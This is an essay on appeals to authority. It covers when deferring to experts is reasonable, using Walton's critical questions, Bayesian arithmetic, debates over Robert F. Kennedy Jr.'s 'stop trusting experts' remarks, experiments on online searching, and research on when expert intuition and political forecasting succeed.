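# Appeals to authority: when to defer to experts and how to judge whether an institution deserves trust

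## What an appeal to authority is

An appeal to authority is an argument that gives someone's word as the reason to believe something. Logic textbooks have long listed it among the fallacies, yet nearly everyone depends on it for most of what they know about medicine, history or the solar system. Most theorists of argument now hold that some appeals to authority are good and some are bad, and they have spent several decades trying to work out how to distinguish them.

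Take a patient with a bad cough. Her doctor listens to her chest, looks at an X-ray and says that she has pneumonia. The patient cannot read an X-ray. If her brother asks how she knows what is wrong with her, "the doctor told me" is her whole answer. Written out, her reasoning runs:

1. E is an expert in field F.
2. E says that p.
3. So p is probably true.

E is the doctor, F is medicine and p is the claim that the patient has pneumonia. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, also gives a version that adds the premise that p lies within F. People easily forget this premise, but it matters because the doctor's opinion about interest rates deserves no more weight than her patient's.

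### Why it is not a proof, and why it can still be good evidence

Unlike a proof, an appeal to authority can have true premises and a false conclusion. A doctor may be a real expert and may really have said "pneumonia", but may have misread the X-ray. The LibreTexts chapter *Evaluating Claims to Expertise* grants this but still counts many such arguments as inductively strong, meaning that the premises make the conclusion likely. Battersby, in *Appeals to Authority*, rejects the word "inductive" and says only that the premises give reasonable support. Walton calls such arguments "defeasible", meaning that it is reasonable to accept the conclusion for now, but new information can overturn it.

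New information can do this in two ways, a distinction Walton takes from the philosopher John Pollock. A *rebutter* is a reason to think the conclusion false, such as a second test that finds no infection. An *undercutter* breaks the link between the testimony and the conclusion without showing the conclusion to be false. If the doctor had picked up another patient's X-ray, the woman with the cough might still have pneumonia, but the doctor's word would no longer be a reason to think so. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) gives another example of an undercutter. Someone sitting in a parked car with their eyes closed hears a man nearby describing the passing traffic by make and colour. The listener has some reason to believe him, but loses it on looking up and seeing that he is wearing a blindfold.

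A novice, someone who doesn't know a field well enough to judge its questions, can rarely find rebutters, which are reasons to think an expert's claim is false. Undercutters, which are reasons to doubt that the expert's word supports the claim, are easier to find. For example, someone who knows no medicine can still discover that a doctor has no licence.

### Locke and the list of fallacies

The Latin name for the appeal, *argumentum ad verecundiam*, comes from John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). Locke described four sorts of argument that people use to win assent, or at least to silence opposition. In the first, the speaker cites men with a reputation for learning, rank or power, so that anyone who disagrees looks proud or insolent. *Verecundia* means modesty or shame, and Locke objected that being too respectful to contradict a man does not make him right. He thought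 that only the fourth sort, *ad judicium*, brings anyone closer to knowledge, because it draws its proofs from "the foundations of knowledge or probability".

Locke's complaint is narrower than the one later writers took from it. In *Forms of Authority and the Real Argumentum ad Verecundiam*, Goodwin (1997) argues that Locke was describing an "authority of dignity", which is separate from expertise and which people cannot defy without seeming shameless. Her main evidence is the Roman Senate of Cicero's day, which could pass no laws and only issue advisory opinions, yet was the most powerful body in the state. When Mark Antony ignored it, Cicero called him insolent and arrogant. Goodwin finds a modern trace of this authority in the client who is too embarrassed to object to a lawyer's advice, so nods, goes home and does something else.

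Battersby credits Locke with naming a fallacy, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry points out that Locke never called the argument a fallacy; other people did that later. Locke did, however, write in another passage of the *Essay*, which Battersby quotes, that other men's opinions floating in our brains make us "not one jot the more knowing", even when they happen to be true.

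In their *Logic* of 1662, Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole complained about people who believe a man because he is old or nobly born. Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1824 about parliamentary debate, set four conditions for a reliable appeal to authority and objected to speakers who cite an authority when they could have given relevant arguments. By 1961 the appeal to authority was one of eighteen informal fallacies in Irving Copi's *Introduction to Logic*, a textbook that many others resembled. In 1970 Charles Hamblin called the whole genre "debased, worn-out and dogmatic".

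In Copi's defence, a later edition of his book, which Goodwin quotes, says that citing an admitted authority within its special field is "in many cases perfectly legitimate", and calls the appeal a fallacy only when the authority speaks outside that field. The Stanford entry makes much the same distinction and adds a second error, relying on only some of the authorities when they disagree. So even the textbook tradition, read carefully, condemns a misuse of the argument and not its form, which means that calling something an appeal to authority is not by itself an objection to it.

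### Epistemic and practical authority

The word "authority" covers two relations that often occur together. An *epistemic authority* is a person or body whose word on a subject is a strong reason to believe it. A *practical authority* has the right to tell others what to do, whether or not its beliefs are reliable. Pearce (2022), in *Astell and Masham on Epistemic Authority and Women's Individual Judgment in Religion*, defines epistemic authority by a duty to believe and practical authority by a duty to obey. The early modern philosopher Mary Astell, one of Pearce's subjects, treated epistemic authority as a kind of practical authority, because she thought that people can and sometimes should believe on command. Few appeals to experts need a duty or command to believe. The patient with the cough has a good reason to believe her doctor even though nobody has ordered her to.

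Many public bodies hold both kinds of authority. Suppose a national health agency announces that cheese from a certain dairy carries dangerous bacteria, and orders shops to stop selling it. The announcement is a report of fact and the order is a rule. A shopkeeper who doubts the laboratory work must still stop selling the cheese. A shopkeeper across the border, where the agency has no power, may ignore the order but has just as much reason to believe the report. Evidence that the agency's laboratory is careless would weaken the report but would not by itself cancel the rule. The agency's legal right to issue the rule does not make it any more likely that the cheese contains the bacteria.

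Goodwin distinguishes the two kinds of authority by asking what people call someone who fails to follow them. A driver who won't pull over for the police is disobedient. A patient who doesn't take the prescribed pills is imprudent, and any harm comes from the illness. Grammar is a poor guide, because "take two of these each morning" is an imperative but is still expert advice. A student can encounter both kinds of authority in a single history essay. Handing it in untyped when the teacher has required typing is disobedient, while contradicting the teacher about a date is imprudent.

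### Who counts as an expert

The discussion so far has assumed that E is an expert. Goldman defines an expert in a field as someone who has a large stock of true beliefs about it, with more true beliefs or fewer false ones than the vast majority of people, and who also has the skills to find true answers to new questions. Being better than average is not enough, since a person who avoids two or three common errors about a subject that nearly everyone gets badly wrong is still not an expert in it. Goldman also allows a weaker sense of the word, for someone who knows the evidence and the literature thoroughly but has reached the wrong conclusions on the main questions.

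Grundmann, in *Experts*, thinks that definitions of this type count the wrong people as experts. He imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but can get immediate answers from a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Max can therefore produce any number of true mathematical beliefs, but he is plainly not a mathematician. Grundmann would define an expert as someone who has more evidence than most people, reasons from it better, and is competent because of those two things. His objection seems right about the meaning of "expert", but it matters less to a listener, who can learn just as much from Max as from his friend if Max passes the answers on faithfully. Much everyday authority works this way. Battersby's example is a schoolteacher who says that the earth goes round the sun. The claim gets its credibility from astronomy, and the teacher only has to pass it on reliably.

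A harder problem is that Goldman's definition describes what an expert is, but people can be regarded as experts without being experts. Goldman calls anyone widely believed to be an expert a "reputational expert", whether or not the belief is correct. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, builds a dilemma from this difference. On the *status* conception, an expert is anyone to whom the public gives a privileged standing on a subject, for example through a post or title. On the *reliability* conception, an expert is someone whose past public answers have mostly turned out right.

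Deferring to experts means believing something because they say it, without checking their evidence. If "expert" means a person with status, the advice to defer is easy to follow but sometimes bad, because people in impressive posts can be biased, badly informed or dishonest. Defining experts as reliable people makes the advice much sounder but very hard to follow. A novice can't know that someone has usually been right without an independent way to find the right answers, and a novice who had one would have little need of the expert.

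Worsnip tentatively suggests a compromise in which we treat people who have the status of experts as experts unless there are strong positive reasons to think them unreliable. Sensible people already do roughly this, but it will not persuade anyone who believes that the institutions conferring the status are corrupt. The dilemma is also weaker than it looks, because anybody can later check some answers, such as an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse, and Goldman gives several other kinds of evidence that a novice can use to compare rival experts.

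### Walton's six questions

Walton's own approach is to put questions to the argument before deciding whether to trust the person. He attaches six to the scheme:

- **Expertise:** How credible is E as an expert?
- **Field:** Is E an expert in the field that p belongs to?
- **Opinion:** What exactly did E say, and does it imply p?
- **Trustworthiness:** Is E personally reliable as a source?
- **Consistency:** Does p agree with what other experts say?
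- **Backup evidence:** Does E's statement rest on evidence?

Asking the third question catches more errors than one might expect, because novices often hear expert opinion second-hand. For example, a doctor who said an X-ray was "consistent with pneumonia" has not said that the patient has pneumonia.

Walton says that raising one of these questions suspends the argument until the question is adequately answered, and that each adequate answer makes the argument stronger. But he recognized that a stubborn listener could keep asking forever, and that it seems unfair for a bare "but is she honest?" to defeat an expert's testimony. He later proposed that the person relying on the expert must answer some of the questions, but that the doubter must give some evidence before the others need an answer.

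The questions may also demand too much. *Expert Authority And Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010) points out that to answer all six, a listener needs to know a huge amount about scientific specialities, credentials, rival experts and what counts as support for a technical claim. This is a more specific version of Worsnip's dilemma. A novice can usually answer the field and opinion questions, but often can't answer the backup question thoroughly. Most people have to settle for learning that evidence exists and that competent critics have looked at it.

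### How much one expert's word should change a belief

The questions help to show whether testimony is worth anything, but they don't give an amount. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, does. It is simplest in terms of odds. The *prior odds* say how likely a claim is compared with its denial before the testimony comes in. The *likelihood ratio* says how much more probable the testimony is if the claim is true than if it is false. To get the new odds, multiply the two:

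$$\frac{P(p \mid \text{yes})}{P(\text{not-}p \mid \text{yes})} = \frac{P(p)}{P(\text{not-}p)} \times \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid p)}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{not-}p)}$$

Suppose a claim has prior odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. An expert says "yes" in 90% of cases where such a claim is true and in 20% of cases where it is false. The likelihood ratio of a "yes" is 90 divided by 20, or 4.5. If the expert says "yes", the odds become 4.5 to 4, and the probability rises to 4.5 out of 8.5, or about 53%.

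Out of 100 such claims, 20 are true and 80 are false. The expert says "yes" to 18 of the true claims and 16 of the false ones, so only 18 of her 34 yeses are correct, or about 53%. Many people expect a figure nearer 90%. She says "no" to 2 true claims and 64 false ones, so a claim she rejects has only about a 3% chance of being true. Her overall accuracy of 82% doesn't show how much less reliable her yeses are than her noes.

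The prior odds matter as much as the expert does. If they had been even, the same "yes" from the same person would have raised the probability to about 82%. Walton's questions mostly concern the likelihood ratio. An expert who would say "yes" whether or not the claim was true, because she is careless or being paid to, has a ratio of 1, so her testimony doesn't change the odds.

The same arithmetic clarifies a dispute about whether arguing from an expert's say-so is fallacious. Moti Mizrahi, as Walton reports him, holds that it is, because studies have found experts to be only slightly more accurate than chance. Walton rejects this view, replying that Mizrahi considers only the bare form "an expert says it, therefore it is true" and leaves out the other premises. Much of the disagreement is about how large an expert's likelihood ratio is. An expert who says "yes" to 55% of true claims and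 45% of false ones has a ratio of about 1.2, which moves a 20% belief to 23%. Mizrahi has a fair case against relying on that expert, but not against relying on one with a ratio of 4.5.

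## Whether to rely on authorities at all

A person could accept all of this and still refuse to rely on experts because they think adults should work out for themselves what to believe. Immanuel Kant defended this ideal in his 1784 essay on enlightenment, where he described immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another person's guidance. He mocked people who let a book do their understanding, a pastor act as their conscience and a doctor choose their diet.

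Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, thinks that modern readers have confused the ideal of autonomy, which is governing one's own beliefs, with the ideal of self-reliance, which is forming them without anyone else's help. She argues that none of Descartes, Locke and Kant defends self-reliance. A patient is autonomous without being self-reliant if she thinks it over and decides that her doctor is the better judge of her cough.

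### The case for relying on nobody

The practical case against relying on experts rests more on the record of official error than on Kant. On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General told the public to stop buying masks, saying they would not protect people from the coronavirus. Five weeks later the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended face coverings. The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, adds in *CNN's Kaitlan Collins Bristles When RFK Jr. Tells Her the Truth* that officials brushed aside questions about natural immunity, a laboratory origin for the virus, whether vaccines would stop its spread, and myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. These complaints vary in strength. Officials did overstate how well the vaccines would stop transmission, and myocarditis did turn out to be a rare side effect, but researchers still disagree about where the virus came from.

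On Tucker Carlson's talk show on 30 June 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a lawyer who had become US health secretary that year, complained that officials had wrongly discouraged Americans from doing their own research on COVID-19, according to Latin Times' *RFK Jr Declares 'Stop Trusting Experts' as He Pledges AI Revamp*. He drew a general conclusion: "We need to stop trusting the experts, right?" Trusting them, he said, is a feature of neither science nor democracy: "it's a feature of religion, and it's a feature of totalitarianism" (quoted in Boyd 2025, *Must Democratic Citizens Think for Themselves?*). He said citizens in a democracy have an obligation to do their own research and reach their own conclusions. He repeated the claim to Scripps News that August, when an interviewer raised medical experts' criticism of his decision to cancel research on mRNA vaccines.

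Kennedy's other remarks are more careful than the slogan. He told CNN that people should trust the science instead of the experts. At a Senate hearing in September 2025, described in IVN's *Who is Right?* (2025), he separated "established science" from a "scientific establishment" that he said the drug industry had co-opted. The comparison with religion has a philosophical precedent. In an essay shared in The Philosopher's *Your Sunday Read* (2026), Nima Bassiri recounts that Paul Feyerabend opened a 1970s attack on the authority of science by supposing that science *is* a religion.

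Simmons-Duffin (2025), in *RFK Jr. undermines trust in expertise*, replays a moment from Kennedy's confirmation process as health secretary. Kennedy said his father had taught him that "people in authority lie", and Senator Tim Kaine cut in, "You're an authority." Someone can have good reasons for distrusting officials and then become one, so the retort doesn't refute Kennedy. But his listeners need to hear those reasons, because by his own rule his word is not enough.

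### Scientists depend on each other too

Kennedy is wrong about science, which depends on scientists trusting one another. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors. The experiment took more working years than one person could supply and drew on several specialities, so each author knew part of the work first-hand and took the rest on the word of colleagues. A physicist who trusted only the science, and none of the people who did it, could not have relied on her own paper.

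Jessica Knurick, a nutrition scientist, offers a different reply to Kennedy in Katie Couric Media's *Don't Trust the Experts?*. She says that he confuses individual experts, who are sometimes biased or wrong, with scientific consensus, which she calls a process and not an authority. Her distinction is useful against a lone doctor selling supplements on a podcast, but novices still depend on somebody to tell them what the consensus is, and they can't inspect the process that produced it.

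Hardwig overstated his case when he concluded that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman imagines someone in the street making a sophisticated mathematical claim. A passer-by who can't check the mathematics can still tell whether the speaker is a mathematics professor she knows or a nine-year-old child, and whether she should believe the claim depends a great deal on which it is. Worsnip reports that philosophers have mostly dropped Hardwig's other claim, that believing something on an expert's word means believing it without evidence, because a reliable person's word is itself evidence.

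Anyone who wants beliefs about particle physics or vaccines has to rely at least partly on other people. This does not settle whom to rely on, so a person could accept Hardwig's point and still refuse to rely on the CDC.

### What it costs to override a better judge

Suppose an expert answers 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and a novice, working alone, answers 65% correctly. If the novice always adopts the expert's answer, she is right 90% of the time. If she wants to keep some independence and overrides the expert in a random half of their disagreements, her accuracy drops to 77.5%.

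The drop is easiest to see by counting. If the two make their mistakes independently, 1,000 questions come out like this:

| | Novice right | Novice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert right** | 585 | 315 |
| **Expert wrong** | 65 | 35 |

They disagree on 380 questions. The expert is right on 315 of those and the novice on 65. Overriding a random half throws away about 157 correct answers and gains about 32, so the total falls from 900 to 775. If she overrides a fraction $f$ of the disagreements at random, her accuracy is

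$$0.90 - 0.25f$$

The 0.25 is the difference between 90% and 65%, so the formula holds even if the expert and the novice tend to make the same mistakes.

People override experts when they feel sure that the expert is wrong, rather than at random, and that feeling might be a good guide. On yes-or-no questions, overriding raises a novice's accuracy only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she does it. She is right in only 17% of the disagreements in the table, so overriding half of them would lower her accuracy, however well she chose. Even if her 190 overrides included all 65 cases in which she was right, she would replace 125 correct answers with wrong ones and end up at 84% accuracy.

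She does better to override the expert rarely, and only when there is a strong warning sign. When they disagree, the odds that the expert is wrong are 65 to 315. A warning sign makes those odds even only if it is nearly five times as common when the expert is wrong as when the expert is right. Learning that the doctor looked at another patient's X-ray could easily be that strong a sign, but a feeling that the diagnosis sounds odd probably isn't.

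An authority that is right 90% of the time still makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 answers, enough to fill a book. Those mistakes would justify ignoring the authority only if the reader could do better than 90%, or could tell in advance which answers would be wrong. A list of mistakes with no count of the correct answers can't establish either condition.

The percentages here are invented, and few people know their own. Worsnip notes that people tend to be overconfident in their own judgment, so most would probably set their figure too high. If Mizrahi is right, the expert's figure is often too high as well, and a well-informed amateur may lose nothing by overriding the expert. Some philosophers go beyond what follows from the arithmetic and hold that an authority's opinion should completely replace one's own reasons, a view called preemption.

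### Mill's argument for dissent

If one novice does better by deferring, it seems that all novices would, but a society in which everyone defers has its own problems. The classic statement of this concern is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Worsnip summarises the tradition that follows it as holding that communities are better at finding the truth when some people are willing to challenge the accepted view, because this forces others to examine it. Many former consensus views were overturned this way. The majority of a large group can also be far more reliable than its individual members, but only if they judge with some independence, and people who copy an expert add no independent judgment. Someone who always defers may also never learn to judge well, and so may continue to need to defer.

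These are good reasons for a society to want dissenters, but much weaker reasons for any one person to disbelieve an expert. Worsnip points out that using them to justify an individual's disbelief requires epistemic consequentialism, the view that what a person should believe depends on whether believing it leads to more knowledge in the long run. Critics of that view reply that a belief is rational if the evidence supports it, whatever good the opposite belief might do. Even a consequentialist has to admit that the woman with the cough will not end medical debate by accepting that she has pneumonia.

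People can also challenge a standard view without disbelieving it. A virologist can spend five years testing a hypothesis she thinks has only a one-in-five chance of being true, and her field will benefit whatever the result. A parent who rejects the standard view of a medicine and declines to use it doesn't test that view. The benefits Mill attributed to dissent come from people who can find the faults in a theory and who keep arguing about them.

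A student can defer to experts and still develop her own skill. She can work through a problem, write down her own conclusion, and then act on the expert's. She gets the practice, and her conclusion remains available as an independent opinion if anyone wants to count opinions. Mill's argument is, however, a reason against publicly advising everyone to simply trust the experts. Worsnip thinks the long-run harms should make people hesitate to promote such advice, since scientists would hear it too.

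### From trusting oneself to trusting others

The arithmetic won't move someone who distrusts experts altogether, because that person will reject the 90%. Zagzebski's argument begins from something that even this person accepts, which is trust in his own mind. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can check that their own senses, memory and reasoning are reliable without using them.
2. So anyone who forms beliefs at all has to trust these faculties to some extent without proof.
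3. Other people have faculties of the same general kind.
4. Trusting one's own while giving no weight to theirs is therefore inconsistent.
5. So the fact that another person believes something is always some reason to believe it, though other reasons may outweigh it.

She adds that the reason is stronger if the other person formed the belief conscientiously, meaning that they used their faculties as well as they could to get the truth. People who conscientiously judge that someone else is more likely than they are to be right about a question should believe what that person believes.

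The argument does not refute a sceptic who also distrusts his own mind, and Zagzebski says she has no solution to that problem. But people who tell others to do their own research are not sceptics of that kind, since their advice only makes sense if the researcher's judgment deserves some trust.

A more serious complaint is that the conclusion is very weak. Charity Anderson, one of the critics Zagzebski answers, worries that a reason so easily outweighed will rarely change what anyone believes. Zagzebski replies that it still changes the starting point, because other people's opinions count as innocent until proven guilty. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (2017), she adds that people rarely notice their own prejudices, though outsiders often do. A group that trusts only its own members, whether a medical establishment or its opponents, therefore loses its best chance of discovering its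 biases.

The philosopher Richard Foley had defended a similar position in 1994. He held that people have "fundamental authority" for one another, meaning that it is reasonable to let others influence us even when we have no special information that they are reliable. Goldman doubts that this authority can be fundamental, for two reasons. First, Foley bases it partly on other people's similarity to oneself, which looks like evidence, and the trust would then be derived from that evidence. Second, Foley says that a person has more initial reason to trust himself than someone else when their opinions conflict. Goldman asks why trust in others should come second to self-trust if it is basic.

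Goldman suggests that ordinary experience might justify trust in testimony without any such principle. Small children mostly hear people talk about things in plain view, such as the cat or the toy under the piano. Because they can see that the speaker sees the thing too, they could learn that people usually talk about what they are in a position to know. He doesn't press the point, but on either account some trust in other people is reasonable. Neither account helps a listener choose between two experts who contradict each other, since the listener has some reason to believe each of them.

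### What people rely on instead

People who reject an official source rarely do the laboratory work themselves. They turn to another source instead, so what matters is how the two sources compare. Boyd notes the irony of people who say nobody should take an expert's word while urging others to take the word of those they consider worth hearing.

Kennedy himself appeals to authority. In the interview with Carlson he said that a 1999 CDC study had found a 1,135% higher risk of autism among vaccinated children and that the agency had buried the result. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, found that the figure came from preliminary data in a conference abstract and that a more rigorous analysis in a peer-reviewed journal did not confirm it. Kennedy had chosen the unchecked version of the study over the checked one. He also cited "5,000 peer-reviewed studies" of vaccine injuries to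 Scripps News, which was an appeal to authority because peer review consists of experts vouching for other experts. In August 2026 he said on CNN that Lyme disease came out of laboratory research. FactCheck.org found no evidence for this in *RFK Jr.’s Falsehood-Filled CNN Interview* (2026).

One man's statements can't establish how common this is, but there is a little evidence about motive. The psychology paper *Do Your Own Research (?)* (2026) used a perceptual task to test whether people drawn to conspiracy theories generally prefer to see evidence for themselves rather than take other people's word. It found only a weak link. This fits the idea that such people differ from others mostly in whom they believe, although a perceptual task is very different from a decision about vaccines.

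Worsnip suggests only that people who are suspicious of experts should examine their preferred sources just as critically, which doesn't mean that the official source is better.

### Experiments on "doing your own research"

For most people, research means typing something into a search engine. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments on how this affects Americans' judgments of news articles. The researchers picked popular recent articles from mainstream and low-quality outlets and had six professional fact-checkers judge each one. Participants then rated the articles as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine. In two experiments, the researchers encouraged or told one group, but not another, to search online first. In the other three, the same people rated an article,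 searched, and rated it again.

| Experiment | Comparison | When people saw the article | Change in rating false articles true | Change in rating true articles true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two groups | Within 48 hours | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2 | Before and after | Within 48 hours | +7.1 points | +2.1 points (not significant) |
| 3 | Before and after | 3 to 6 months later | +6.6 points | +4.7 points |
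| 4 (COVID-19 only) | Before and after | Within 72 hours | +6.7 points | +3.0 points (not significant) |
| 5 | Two groups | Within 72 hours | +10.7 points | +15 points |

In all five experiments, searching made people more likely to believe false articles. In the second, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false.

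The last column shows that in both experiments with separate groups, searching raised belief in true articles more than in false ones. The usual summary, that searching misleads people, is therefore incomplete. Searching seems to have made people readier to believe whatever they were checking. Someone who mostly reads accurate news could benefit from that, while someone who checks only stories that already look doubtful probably would not. Searching looks worse in the before-and-after experiments, but they had no group that rated the articles twice without searching, so some of the change may come from being asked twice.

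The fifth experiment, which recorded Google's results, found that searching increased belief in false articles among people for whom at least a tenth of the links came from unreliable news sites, but not among people who saw only very reliable ones. When people searched for a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable source in the top ten results, compared with 21% of other searches. One false story claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included that phrase, 63% returned at least one unreliable result, while searches that used "famine" without "engineered" before it returned none. Few reputable outlets use the phrase, so searching for it can bring up the unreliable sites that do. Aslett and colleagues caution that this part of the evidence is correlational, since participants chose their own search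 terms.

*Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the search records from that experiment and concluded that how people search matters more than whether they do. People who correctly identified a false article had made more searches (1.82 on average against 1.53), got results from better sources and borrowed fewer words from the headline. But the reanalysis covered only people who had searched, so it can't show how they would have done without searching. The paper's new experiment has the same limitation, because all 200 participants searched to check one misleading article each. About 59% identified the article as false and 31% believed it. Some participants saw a tip, such as to use their own words or to read all the results before searching again, but no tip significantly improved the quality of the results they found.

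*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports a result in the other direction. After 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched the internet, their average credibility score for the videos' content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Participants had not found the videos very credible to begin with, and reliable pages about COVID-19 were by then easy to find. Searching probably helps when reliable sources have already covered the claim and hurts when only unreliable ones have.

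These experiments compared searching with guessing unaided, and the benefit of searching is uncertain even over guessing. None of them compared searching with asking a competent expert.

Nathan Ballantyne, Jared Celniker and David Dunning stress in *"Do Your Own Research"* (2022) that novices lack the knowledge they would need to notice what they have missed, so a little research can raise their confidence faster than their accuracy. When their tips failed, Elsweiler and colleagues similarly suspected that participants who were sure of their own skills may have thought they didn't need the tips.

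Neil Levy, in *Do Your Own Research!* (2022), agrees that amateur research on expert subjects is more likely to destroy knowledge than to add to it. He still recommends exploring a subject to understand it, without expecting to confirm or overturn what the experts say. The woman with pneumonia could read about antibiotics this way and bring better questions to her doctor. Levy's rule would sometimes stop a novice from catching a real mistake, though the arithmetic above suggests it would prevent many more false alarms. It also allows research into the experts themselves, such as whether the doctor has a licence.

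### Whether deference is undemocratic

Kennedy's claim about citizenship resembles a more careful academic argument by Han van Wietmarschen. According to Worsnip, van Wietmarschen argues that some political deference conflicts with the democratic ideals that citizens should decide political questions on grounds they can justify to everyone else and that they should all have an equal opportunity to influence the outcome. Expertise also tends to follow education, which societies distribute unequally by race and class, so in practice a rule of deferring to experts often requires disadvantaged people to believe privileged ones.

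Worsnip illustrates the worry with a totalitarian state that has convinced its citizens that everything it does is wise and just. It could win free and fair elections, but the voters' opinions would not be authentically their own.

The example shows that sincere agreement isn't enough for democracy, but not that trusting experts has the same defect everywhere. Kennedy is right that totalitarian governments demand trust in approved experts, but the defect lies in the penalties for disagreeing. When a state punishes dissent, scientists will endorse the official line whether or not it is true, so their endorsement has a likelihood ratio close to 1, which means it is almost no evidence. Where rival scientists can publish and journalists can investigate, agreement among experts is evidence, and citizens can withdraw their trust when they learn something that counts against it.

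Boyd accepts that democracies should protect people's freedom to think for themselves, and may even oblige them to use it, but he denies that this could require anyone to stop listening to specialists. A voter who had to research every issue on the ballot from scratch would never finish. Unequal access to expertise is an injustice, but a poor patient with pneumonia gains nothing by distrusting her doctor. The remedy is wider education and more diverse professions.

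Citizens who defer to experts about facts still have a good deal to decide. In *We can't trust experts, but we can't live without them*, the sociologist Reiner Grundmann calls the wholesale rejection of expertise a radical mistake, but he also says that scientists' facts do not by themselves imply what anyone should do. A voter can accept an epidemiologist's estimate of how fast a virus spreads and still decide for herself whether schools should close.

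## Whether the question is one that experts can answer

The arithmetic in favour of deferring depends on the expert being right much more often than the novice, and on some questions no one is. For example, people who have studied the stock market for decades can hardly predict the price of a particular share. A novice therefore has to consider whether experts can answer the question before assessing a particular expert.

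### When experience produces skill

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgment goes wrong. Gary Klein, another psychologist, spent much of his studying fire commanders and nurses whose intuition was impressively good. When they compared their views, they expected to disagree and mostly didn't. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, conclude that skilled judgment depends on two conditions:

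- a regular environment, in which there are stable links between signs that people can observe and what happens next
- a chance to learn those links, through long practice with quick and clear feedback

Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

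The same two conditions give very different results for four other professions:

| | Is the environment regular? | Is the feedback quick and clear? |
|---|---|---|
| **Weather forecaster** | Yes for the next few days, much less so after that | Yes, because tomorrow's weather arrives tomorrow |
| **Anaesthetist** | Yes, because the drugs affect breathing and blood pressure in known ways | Yes during the operation, but not for problems that appear weeks later |
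| **Stock picker** | Hardly, because the price already reflects what the public knows | Prices change daily, but luck is hard to tell from skill |
| **Political commentator** | Hardly, for events years away | No, it comes late and people argue about what it means |

A profession can also meet the conditions for one task but not for another. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Auditors are good at checking how much money customers owe a company but may be much worse at spotting fraud. A financial analyst may judge correctly that a company will do well and still have no idea whether its shares are cheap, because other investors can see this too.

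Feedback can also be quick, clear and misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and he was usually right because he spread the disease himself by not washing his hands between patients.

An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for these checks. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would perform. Reports from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he still felt certain.

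The two conditions are about intuitive judgments. A geologist who says that a rock is 300 million years old gets no feedback on whether she is right, but she can date it by several methods that would disagree if one were badly wrong. A novice can therefore also ask whether anyone has tested the claim in a way that could have shown it to be false.

### Predicting politics

The best-known evidence about political experts comes from an almost 20-year study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made some 28,000 predictions. According to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*, participants divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

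The average expert's predictions were only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. Tetlock called the experts who explained everything with one big idea "hedgehogs", and those who drew on many ideas and often changed direction "foxes". The hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, while the foxes did better and sometimes beat the simple rule, though not by much. Gardner and Tetlock add that a doctorate or a professorship gave experts almost no advantage over an attentive reader of a good newspaper.

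Kahneman and Klein concluded that long-term political forecasting is impossible. They asked readers to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. History would have been very different, but nobody could say how.

Tetlock's later work makes that verdict look too strong. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) complain that reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts had done. The specialists had struggled to beat people from other fields, but they were not as bad as dart-throwing chimpanzees, and the original results didn't cover forecasts beyond five years. The new paper scores some old predictions that reached up to 25 years ahead. Tetlock had asked in 1988 and 1997 which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons, and in 1997 which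 borders would change. When the forecasts were checked against events up to 2022, specialists had beaten generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

This is modest evidence, because the samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think. The result also depends partly on chance, since a nuclear war before 2022 would have eliminated the specialists' advantage.

Forecasts of nearer events have been better studied. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group estimated the probability of hundreds of events, mostly between a month and a year away. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the winning team, which was made up of volunteers. Tournaments like this also make it possible to score individual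 forecasters, which helps when experts disagree.

The organisers left out easy questions by choosing ones to which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. Every measurement of expert accuracy depends on a choice like this. As Tetlock and colleagues remark, it didn't take a genius to see that Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to build a bomb. Experts would do very well on a test full of such questions, but so would most other people.

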